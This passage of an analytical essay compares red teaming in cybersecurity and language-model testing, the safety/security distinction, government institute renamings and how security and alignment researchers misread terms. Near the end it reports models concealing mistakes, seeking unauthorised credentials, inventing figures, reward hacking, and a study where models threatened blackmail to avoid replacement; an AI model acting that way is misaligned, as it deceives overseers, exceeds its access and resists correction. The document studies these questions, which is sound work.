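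The workers made 38,961 attacks. Nearly half were on a single version of the chatbot, because the researchers needed training data for the scoring model. The exercise therefore served both to test the chatbot and to collect data.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately did not define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective, so the workers decided what counted. In a security exercise, the organisation has usually decided beforehand what it wants to protect. Leaving the term open can turn up harms that nobody had thought to list, but it makes the results harder to interpret. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect what a small group thought to try.

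The study also used red teaming to compare models. Chatbots trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), while the other types showed no such trend. At every size, the hardest chatbots to red-team were those that generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. But these chatbots tended to avoid harm by being evasive, so a model can do well against a red team by being less useful, and the attackers have no reason to measure usefulness.

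The term reached a wider public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a red teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. One challenge was to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number. Extracting the card number resembles theft, but most people would call the wrong answer a hallucination, and a user could cause it by accident. Some of the organisers acknowledged that their use of "AI red-teaming" was ambiguous.

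### Two exercises with the same name

The typical exercises in the two fields differ in almost every respect:

| | Cybersecurity | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An organisation, including its computers, staff and buildings | A model, or a chatbot built on it, usually reached through prompts |
| Goal | To learn whether a realistic adversary could get in and whether anyone would respond | To find harmful or unwanted output, often so that the developer can train the model to avoid it |
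| Rules | An agreement with the host on scope, limits, legal protection and which adversary to imitate | Instructions to the testers and perhaps a time limit, often with no particular adversary in mind |
| Defender | Security staff, sometimes organised as a blue team | The model's training and any filters around it |
| What counts as a finding | A way to reach the agreed objective, or a failure to detect the attempt | A reply that a person or a program judges to be harmful |

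Published research shows the same division. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cybersecurity red teams and 99 about AI red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team and its host normally agree on the rules.

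However, companies may do work they don't publish, and some combine the two practices. CSET notes that Google's account of its red teaming includes attempts to steal a model and plant hidden triggers in one, and that NVIDIA includes tabletop exercises in which staff talk through a possible failure. There is strong evidence that "red teaming" acquired a new meaning, but the old one is still in use, sometimes within the same company.

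### Is it really red teaming?

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that red teaming, as usually practised on language models, is closer to boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown ways for a system to fail. Getting a chatbot to produce abuse and retraining it later explores the harm the chatbot might do, but does not show whether anyone can detect and stop an adversary. Khlaaf thinks the distinction matters because a security term implies the rigour of a security exercise, and a test without that rigour may give people false assurance.

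The older meaning of *red teaming* is looser than this argument suggests. Brundage and colleagues treated the blue team as optional, and the National Security Agency's early teams looked for weaknesses to fix, much as AI testers do. Khlaaf's proposed replacement, *stress testing*, is also imperfect. Unlike an engineer overloading a bridge, the workers at Anthropic were trying to outwit what they tested, a chatbot that Anthropic had, in some versions, trained to resist them. But the term has one advantage over *red teaming*, which is that nobody would take it to mean that a company had tested its security staff.

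Feffer and colleagues are more concerned with how little the term "red teaming" requires of those who use it than with which field it belongs to. They examined six exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the DEF CON event. Some organisations investigated a specific danger, such as risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Some used experts, some used crowds and some used other language models. Crowds with little time tended to concentrate on whatever was easy to elicit, so risks that took more effort could go untested. The organisers published specific examples of what they found in only half of the cases.

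Someone who learns only that a company red-teamed its model doesn't know which risks the testers looked for, how hard they tried or whether anyone fixed what they found. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on *security theatre*, a term for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. But they accept that companies may test effectively in private, and that "red teaming" may be useful as a loose label for many kinds of evaluation.

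The six cases support the complaint about vagueness better than the charge of theatre. Feffer and colleagues found them through public reports and news stories, which leave out much of what companies do. They also analysed comments that organisations sent to a US government agency, and concluded that talk of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. Such comments can show what people say about red teaming, but not whether it changed a decision. Showing that would require a case in which a regulator accepted a red team's report in place of a stricter test.

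The proposed remedy is a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. They include which version of the model the team will test, what adversary it has in mind, whether its resources match that adversary's, and who is responsible for fixing the problems it finds. The answers would let readers see what the team did, so it would matter less whether the exercise was called "red teaming".

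### Wider or stricter?

Two proposals for improving AI red teaming would each revive a different older practice. Majumdar and colleagues want to revive the critical review that the Army taught at Fort Leavenworth. They think companies that wait to test a finished model start too late. In their view, a red team should work at every stage, from the first idea to the system's retirement, and include lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers. It should begin by asking whether the problem needs AI.

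Sinha and colleagues regard AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, and want it to be as disciplined. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in the model or in the ordinary software around it, so a team that tests only the model may miss the easiest way in. They recommend that teams imitate specific adversaries, agree on rules of engagement with the host and report what they find through established channels. In one case, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness, which Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented.

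Some researchers object that AI differs too much from other software for this to work, and that it needs its own centres for reporting flaws. For example, many weaknesses in models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that security engineers already deal with such problems. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block the known exploits and make new ones harder to develop. The reply is persuasive about adversaries, but honest users can also come to harm.

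The three approaches might find different problems in the chatbot that gives parents paracetamol doses. A critical review of the sort Majumdar and colleagues recommend could conclude that the chatbot shouldn't give doses at all. A team following Sinha's advice would ask who might want to change a dose, and might discover that altering the app's database is easier than fooling the model. The stress test Khlaaf describes could include unusual weights, mixed units and misspelled drug names, and would be the most likely of the three to find an error that affects an honest parent.

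A company could therefore adopt all three proposals, despite the argument over the name. The proposal to use cybersecurity as a model also comes partly from the critics, since Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari helped write both that paper and the one on security theatre.

### What practitioners say they do

Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters* (2025), all of whom red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees' ideas of the job varied with their employers. People at outsourcing firms described imitating hackers to find flaws in a system. Others compared themselves to content moderators who work in advance, or to security guards for the AI.

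Several people did the work of both teams, attacking a system and then recommending repairs. At one large social media company, four colleagues each monitored a set list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond it. This has little in common with playing an opponent, who would choose words that weren't on the list. Red teaming also often happened just before release, when the design was hard to change.

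One interviewee described an exercise in which the team had an AI system generate false information about a weather disaster. The bosses first thought the material might attract users on social media, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the interviewee said. The organisation limited its own test because the bosses wanted a good result. They would presumably have disliked the same result if the exercise had been called a "stress test".

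Researchers who build collections of test prompts have a different idea of red teaming. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections, 15 of them PhD students. Twenty described red teaming as searching the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, although real users can gradually get a model to fail over a long conversation.

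Like the search for adversarial examples in images, this search can be done without specifying who is attacking or why. One interviewee said that red teaming of language models had appeared with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, although Ganguli and colleagues had published their work that September and the military term was decades old. Some people apparently learned the term in its new sense without knowing the older one.

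Neither study can show how common each meaning is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues left out projects about security exploits when they recruited, and Ren and colleagues left out people whose work didn't concern harm to users. Both choices suited the researchers' questions but would have excluded some of the people most likely to use the term the way security engineers do.

### How one model can score both 1% and 63%

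Researchers who treat red teaming as a search often report an attack success rate. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), this usually means the share of *goals* that an attacker achieves, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. One goal might be to get instructions for building a fraudulent website. An attacker may try many times to achieve a goal, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow.

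Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If every goal is equally difficult, a researcher who allows one attempt per goal will correctly report a success rate of about 1%, and another who allows 100 attempts per goal on the same model will correctly report about 63%.

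The increase also depends on how the successes are distributed across goals. If attempts at one goal in a hundred always succeeded and attempts at the others never did, the rate would be 1% however many times the researcher tried. Converting one kind of rate into the other therefore requires the results for each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Meta's Llama 2. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. With their own method, they generated 392 replies for each goal, picked the most promising and counted a success if it was harmful. With the older method, they generated a single reply after a long search for the best prompt. The gap might reflect a better method, more attempts or both, and we can't tell which from the two figures.

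An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues suggests that the number of attempts can matter a great deal. They took 160 prompts from another study, in which a version of Llama 2 had given harmful replies to 31% on a single try. The rate was 83% when they used no jailbreak but tried each prompt 50 times, with a setting that made the replies more random. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% with about 50 tries, and many of the others below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a sophisticated jailbreak may do little better than repeating the same question.

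The danger determines which rate is more useful. A parent who asks once about a dose needs to know how often a single answer is wrong. A criminal can ask all night and needs only one useful answer, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is more relevant. A test that doesn't specify an adversary gives no reason to prefer either rate.

The judge, usually another model or a simple program, can also distort the comparison. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give a harmful reply half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, that model's measured rate will be (0.76 × 0.5) + (0.16 × 0.5), or 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate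 will be 60%. The second model looks more dangerous only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

Sometimes the goals aren't harmful. The 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer under any reasonable reading of its developer's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A high "attack success rate" on these prompts may therefore partly mean that the model responded appropriately to reasonable questions.

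These objections apply to comparisons of rates, not to red teaming that only looks for examples of what can go wrong.

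## Where is the line between AI safety and AI security?

Khlaaf counts most red teaming of language models as safety work, although the people who do it talk about attacks and adversaries. Whether that is right depends on the line between safety and security, which researchers draw in at least three ways. The line is also harder to draw because *safety* has taken on a much broader meaning in AI. Since 2025, the British and American governments have removed the word from the names of the institutes they set up to test AI models.

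### How safety widened

Fearnley and Habli measure the change against the safety engineer's definition of safety, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They chose this baseline because many researchers treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, industrial standards already use the definition, and engineers broadly agree on what it means.

By that definition, a hospital system that recommends an overdose is unsafe. Engineers would traditionally have called a system that gives some ethnic groups later appointments unfair, but not unsafe unless the delay made people ill. Many people now would call it unsafe. In 2024, for instance, the UK's AI Safety Institute included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties". Fearnley and Habli call this broadening "horizontal creep". Another of their examples is existential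 risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

The meaning of *safety* has also expanded to include milder harms. Engineers traditionally considered death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Some AI researchers want safety tests to cover emotional wellbeing too, because regular chatbot use can leave people distressed or dependent.

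Existential risk is the least convincing of these examples. Extinction would harm human health on the largest possible scale, so the engineers' definition arguably covers it already. Fearnley and Habli answer that the worry also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. But existential risk is new only in comparison with safety engineering. AI safety itself grew out of concerns in the mid-2000s about hypothetical superintelligent machines, according to Lin, Sun and Shroff's *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025).

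Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of *safety* has widened, and see both benefits and costs. The wider meaning encourages developers to consider how different harms interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If *safety* can mean many things, the developer has to specify which harms the argument covers.

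A wide definition of safety creates conflict between researchers with different priorities and overloads the term. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". A wide definition also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety, which is called *safetywashing*. The evidence for conflict is better than the evidence for improved safety cases, because Fearnley and Habli quote people who are already arguing but describe the improvement mainly as an opportunity.

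### Three ways to draw the line

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security does the reverse. Khlaaf's definition of security refers to "often adversarial" outside agents or conditions, so it can also cover accidental damage from outside.

Lin and colleagues draw the line by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Their main illustration is a message from Alice to Bob. To guard against noise in transmission, Alice adds a checksum, a short number she computes from the message by a public rule. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits. The message 125 then has the checksum 8. If noise turns 125 into 155, Bob gets 11 instead of 8 and knows that something is wrong.

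An adversary who changes 125 to 155 can also change the checksum from 8 to 11, because anyone can add the digits. To detect this tampering, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Lin and colleagues argue that AI also needs different tools for accidents and for attacks, and that people who use *safety* and *security* interchangeably may choose the wrong ones.

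*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines several distinctions between safety and security. One is the direction of harm, as in Khlaaf's account. Another is the threat model, where security work assumes an adversary and safety work has mostly considered accidents. This resembles the distinction by intent, which classifies events, but a threat model is part of the analysis, so engineers can assume an adversary before anyone has attacked.

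The assumption changes the mathematical problem. Write *L*(*m*, *x*) for the harm done when model *m* receives input *x*. In simplified form, a safety engineer looks for the model with the lowest average harm over ordinary inputs, and a security engineer looks for the model whose worst case is least bad:

safety: minimise over *m* the average of *L*(*m*, *x*)

security: minimise over *m* the maximum of *L*(*m*, *x*)

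Suppose one chatbot gives a dangerous dose in answer to one ordinary question in 10,000, but always does so when a question contains an odd phrase. Another does so for one ordinary question in 1,000, and no phrasing raises that rate above one in five. The first chatbot is better on safety because it fails less often on ordinary questions, but worse on security because an attacker who knows the phrase can make it fail every time. Qi and colleagues add that security is a continuing contest, because attackers adapt to each defence.

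### Where the definitions disagree

Applied to four cases, the definitions give these answers:

| Case | Direction of harm | Intent | Assumed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a legal citation for an honest lawyer | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A user jailbreaks a model to get dangerous information | Safety, because the information endangers other people | Security | Security |
| Someone poisons a model's training data | Security, and also safety if the model then hurts people | Security | Security |
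| An agent deletes a user's files unasked | Safety if the files are outside the system, security if they are part of it | Safety | Safety, unless the analyst treats the agent as an adversary |

The invented citation is a safety problem on every definition, but only because AI researchers use *safety* broadly. Engineers who think of safety as protection from injury might just call it a defect. Khlaaf's definition includes monetary assets, so a fine for the lawyer would count as harm.

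Jailbreaks show the difference between AI safety and AI security most clearly. Critics of jailbreak research say that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is too naive to be dangerous. If so, the safety problem is small. Qi and colleagues reply that the model's refusal is worth protecting in itself, so breaking it is a security failure even if the advice is useless. They think that studying such failures now will prepare researchers for models that give more dangerous advice. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't make a harmless jailbreak urgent for the company that receives the report.

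Intent is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. A novelist who jailbreaks a model to research a plot intends to get past the refusal but not to hurt anyone. Lin and colleagues define security in terms of intentional attacks and describe the attackers as malicious, so it is unclear whether the novelist counts as an attacker. The developer usually can't tell the novelist from a criminal who types the same words.

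The definitions agree about the poisoned data only because somebody poisoned it deliberately. If a program that collects training text had instead picked up a mistyped table of drug doses, Lin's definition would make this a safety problem because nobody intended it, while Khlaaf's could make it a security problem because something outside the system damaged it. The repair would be the same whether the error was accidental or deliberate, but prevention would differ, because a check that catches typing errors may miss false doses chosen to look plausible.

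Whether deleting the files is a security failure depends partly on what the system includes. If the agent and the files are on the same company server, an administrator could reasonably call the deletion a loss of integrity and availability, and so a security failure. Lin and colleagues would still call it a safety failure, because the adversaries they consider are people, such as hackers and malicious insiders, and they class misaligned objectives as a safety concern.

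Qi and colleagues worry that such differences could affect regulation. In their hypothetical example, academics ask for rules on "AI safety" and mean to include security. Officials who are used to separating the two take the narrower meaning, and the rules leave security out. Qi and colleagues do not identify a law in which this happened. The danger is presumably greater in languages that have one word for both, such as German.

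The line between safety and security can decide who gets funding. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a separate programme on defences. Both funders stated what they wanted, so this division of labour was deliberate.

### Is alignment part of safety?

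Many AI researchers treat alignment as a central part of safety. Khlaaf says that it is not part of safety at all. The argument has four steps:

1. An aligned system is one whose goals and behaviour match human values.
2. Engineers use *system requirement* for a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intentions or needs.
3. Those intentions and needs express human values, so alignment is a kind of system requirement.
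4. Safety concerns the harm that a system may cause even when it meets its requirements, so meeting them cannot establish that it is safe.

A self-driving car can change lanes correctly and still be unsafe because it cuts in front of somebody. Khlaaf thinks the confusion between intended behavior and safety has allowed developers to "abdicate safety."

An alignment researcher could reply that human values include not hurting people, so a car that endangers other drivers is not fully aligned. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and argues that however good the intentions behind a system, its designers will fail to foresee some of its effects, and somebody still has to look for hazards and estimate the risks.

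A better reply is that requirements and safety requirements do differ, but a developer has to get a learned model to follow both. In a conventional car, engineers can write the rule about lane boundaries into the software. If they try to teach a model the rule by example, it may learn something slightly different, such as obeying the rule only in conditions that resemble its tests. Finding out what the model learned and correcting it is alignment work. Khlaaf's own observation that a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns, supports this reply.

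A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would weaken the evidence in any safety case, since the tests would no longer predict its behaviour in use. Safety engineers would have to treat misalignment as a possible cause of hazards, as they do a faulty sensor.

Khlaaf could answer that developers should put the protection outside the model. An app that checks every dose against a table does not depend on what the model has learned. Such checks work well for doses, where the limit is a number, but less well for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because nobody can list every harmful program in advance. Khlaaf is right that alignment cannot replace a search for hazards, but alignment is part of what makes a system safe when developers rely on the model's own behaviour for protection.

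### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf made a broader accusation in 2025 with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* accuses AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". Khlaaf and Myers West mean that AI developers apply the established terms of safety engineering to their own vaguer methods, and so gain credibility that the methods have not earned.

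Their standard of comparison comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate risks and leave it to society to decide which ones to accept. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Public institutions set a limit on risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.
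2. Engineers work out how reliable the system's protections must be to stay within the limit. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protection may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.
3. The developer writes a safety case to show that the system meets this target in the setting where people will use it.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have confused these steps. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, bases a target for robustness on a safety case, although a safety case is meant to show that a system meets an existing target. Other proposals would have developers argue that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining one or giving an acceptable probability. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the companies are, in effect, deciding for themselves how many deaths are tolerable.

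They are most concerned about military uses. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's score on general puzzles is little evidence of whether it can safely help select targets. Officials who read that a model has a "safety case" may still assume it has met the standards they know from other equipment.

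The US Vice-President, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, then called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that he could dismiss safety in this way because AI researchers had detached the word from reliability and associated it with speculation.

The paper argues convincingly that AI companies use *safety case* differently from engineers. It does not show that an official approved a military system because of the term, and Vance might have said the same thing if every AI researcher had kept to the engineers' definition. *Revisionism* also implies that developers lowered an existing standard, but Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that governments have never agreed on acceptable levels of risk for AI, so a company that waited for an official threshold could not write a safety case.

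Fearnley and Habli are more hopeful about the same development. They cite work extending safety cases to existential risk as a chance to make developers state their assumptions. The two views are compatible if a vague safety case is better than none but worse than one a nuclear regulator would accept.

### Why governments dropped the word

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
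| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Between July and October 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

According to the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the British institute's new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from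 the start.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other government programmes were dealing with bias. He also said that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore them. *Security* here evidently means national security, which matches none of the three definitions above. A model that harmed people without a malicious user would be a safety problem under all three, but such a model remained within the AI Security Institute's remit.

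eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. The institute's own list of safety-relevant properties from 2024, which included discrimination, supports that reading of its stated scope. Kyle's assurance could still be true if the institute had done little work on bias in practice. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, was more concerned about its partnership with defence scientists. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that it would investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready.

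The American government gave almost the opposite reason for its change. CIO Dive quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025), which houses the centre, described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks for it to examine, and all three were also on the British list.

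Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Both could be right, since a centre can run similar tests even if the government intends to do less with the results.

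The centre's name remained unsettled. In June 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) considered a bill to establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the committee approved the bill. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) still used CAISI on 21 July, but by 12 October *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) was using CAISSI. The change fits President Trump's campaign to rename artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", which *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes.

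The clearest change in any of these bodies' published work came in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) says that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Lack of leadership or political pressure could explain why publication stopped at least as well as the new name. More generally, these governments announced their new priorities and new names together, so the renamings show politicians choosing words to suit their decisions and are poor evidence that the words caused the decisions.

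The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced on 9 December 2025 that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had adopted a new name at a meeting in San Diego. The stated reason was to help the science of measurement keep pace with AI, though MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul, where the network continued its work on best practice for evaluating models. That work is weak evidence that the new name changed what the members do, because the original mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had already described them as bodies that "facilitate AI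 safety and evaluation".

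## Where do security and alignment researchers misread each other?

Security and alignment researchers often use the same terms, such as *threat model*, *trusted* and *robust*, to mean different things. Both groups now work on language models, sometimes in the same company. They also disagree about whether a model can itself be an adversary, and agreeing on definitions would not settle that. The question became practical in 2026 because AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and people had to decide how to describe what had happened.

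### "Threat model", "trusted" and "robust"

In security, a threat model describes an opponent. For a hospital assistant that reads email, the opponent might be a stranger who wants patients' records and can send messages but cannot log in. Engineers then test the assistant against that stranger and set aside, for now, a thief with the administrator's password. Qi and colleagues write that the risks in an adversarial threat model "largely result from the deliberate actions of adversaries".

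Alignment researchers often use "threat model" to mean an account of how a catastrophe could happen. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides such an account into a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system "leads to existential catastrophe". In 2022 Shah's colleagues at DeepMind reviewed the published threat models. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorts them by the technical cause of the catastrophe and the path that leads to it. It then describes a threat model that the whole team found plausible, in which developers scale up existing methods, a model learns a goal they did not intend, and the model seeks power to achieve that goal.

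DeepMind's story doesn't require a hostile actor at the start. A security reviewer who looks for the opponent's abilities in an alignment paper may find none and conclude that the paper has no threat model. The security and alignment senses of "threat model" overlap only late in the story, once the AI model has aims and abilities of its own that a security engineer could list.

*Trusted* is more likely to mislead, because its two senses are nearly opposites. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* defines a trusted component as one "whose failure can break the security policy", and uses *trustworthy* for one that won't fail. A security engineer who calls a hospital's database administrator trusted is pointing out a danger, because a thief in that job could break the hospital's security policy.

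Researchers in AI control try to get useful work from a model that may be working against its developer. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues call a model trusted if they are confident it will not deliberately undermine them, usually because it is too weak to do so. They treat GPT-3.5 as trusted and the more capable GPT-4 as untrusted.

Suppose a hospital wants a powerful model to update its table of drug doses and a weaker, older model to check each change. The security engineer warns that both models are trusted, and an alignment researcher objects that only the older one is. Both are right, because they use "trusted" differently. The engineer means that a failure by either model could let a tenfold dose into the table. The researcher means that nobody has ruled out the powerful model entering a wrong dose deliberately. A manager who knew neither sense might think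 the engineer was vouching for a model that the researcher distrusted, when both want to restrict it. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every change would make the powerful model less trusted in the engineer's sense, but no more trusted in the researcher's.

Safety researchers often call a model *robust* if it behaves well under unfamiliar conditions, such as when a parent asks about a dose in a dialect that was rare in the training text. Security researchers use the word to mean that a system withstands an opponent who keeps changing tactics. Refusal training can be robust in the first sense but not in the second.

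Qi and colleagues complain that people cite successful jailbreaks to dismiss safety training. They argue that the training reduces accidental harm even though attackers can get around it. They draw a parallel with image classifiers, where Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that a defence that attackers had already beaten could still help with ordinary problems such as blur. The parallel is a good reason to report robustness to attacks separately from robustness to ordinary problems, but it doesn't help a company whose product faces determined attackers.

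### Does an AI developer need a security mindset?

In a 2008 column, the security writer Bruce Schneier described the *security mindset* as thinking about how to make things fail, whereas engineers usually think about how to make them work. His example was an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer mailed a card to the manufacturer, which sent a tube of live ants to whatever address was on it. Most people would notice that ants can be sent by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send them to anyone you named.

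In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, extended the idea to AI in a pair of fictional dialogues. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, distinguishes the two habits in its title. An engineer with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them one at a time, such as by encrypting a website's password list and guarding the key. An engineer with a security mindset looks for a design that depends on fewer assumptions, such as storing only a scrambled version of each password, produced by a calculation that is very hard to reverse, which leaves no key to steal.

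Yudkowsky thought that developers of powerful AI would need the second habit. A system that searches hard enough for ways to reach a goal will find the exceptions its designers overlooked in their rules.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in a long 2023 essay that lessons from computer security carry over poorly to AI. Security is hard because an intelligent opponent works against the engineer, and Pope argued that training a model involves no such opponent. The developers choose the examples and the rewards, and the training procedure is not an agent trying to defeat them. On this view, a developer who borrows from security will expect hostility from what is only a learning process.

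Pope is right that a learning process isn't an enemy, but a search can find a flaw without hostile intent. A coding model that earns its reward by printing the expected answers, for example, has exploited a flaw in its developer's test. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on this kind of search. His conclusion that developers should prepare as they would for an intelligent attacker needs further support, because a model that finds one flaw by chance may not look for another.

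The main question is therefore whether the model itself may be an adversary, choosing actions because they defeat a protection. If it can't be, developers can test it in the conditions it will be used in and guard against human attackers separately. If it can, good test results are weaker evidence that it is safe, because an adversary would also behave well during a test.

AI control researchers try to avoid having to settle whether a model is hostile by assuming, for planning purposes, that it is, much as a bank counts its tills every night without accusing the cashiers. This is sensible when a failure would do serious harm, but the extra checks slow the work down, and no amount of good behaviour by the model can disprove the assumption.

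The strong form of Pope's objection became harder to defend in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's models concealed mistakes, sought credentials they had no authority to use or passed messages between environments that were supposed to be separate. One model invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Some of this happened during training, where Pope thought there was no opponent.

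The incidents don't show that any model had a lasting aim of its own. Most of the models seem to have been trying to complete a task or get a better score, as one would expect if training had rewarded cheating. But an engineer who has to protect a system from such a model may not care which explanation is right.

Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both missing controls and models that had advanced faster than the company expected. The security experts and Chen seem to understand each other well but put different weight on two causes that can both be real.

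### The model as an insider

Security engineers use the term *insider threat* for the possibility that someone with legitimate access will harm their own organisation. CISA's definition covers carelessness as well as malice.

In June 2025 Anthropic borrowed the term "insider threat" for *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*, a study by Lynch and colleagues. They put sixteen models from several developers into simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair.

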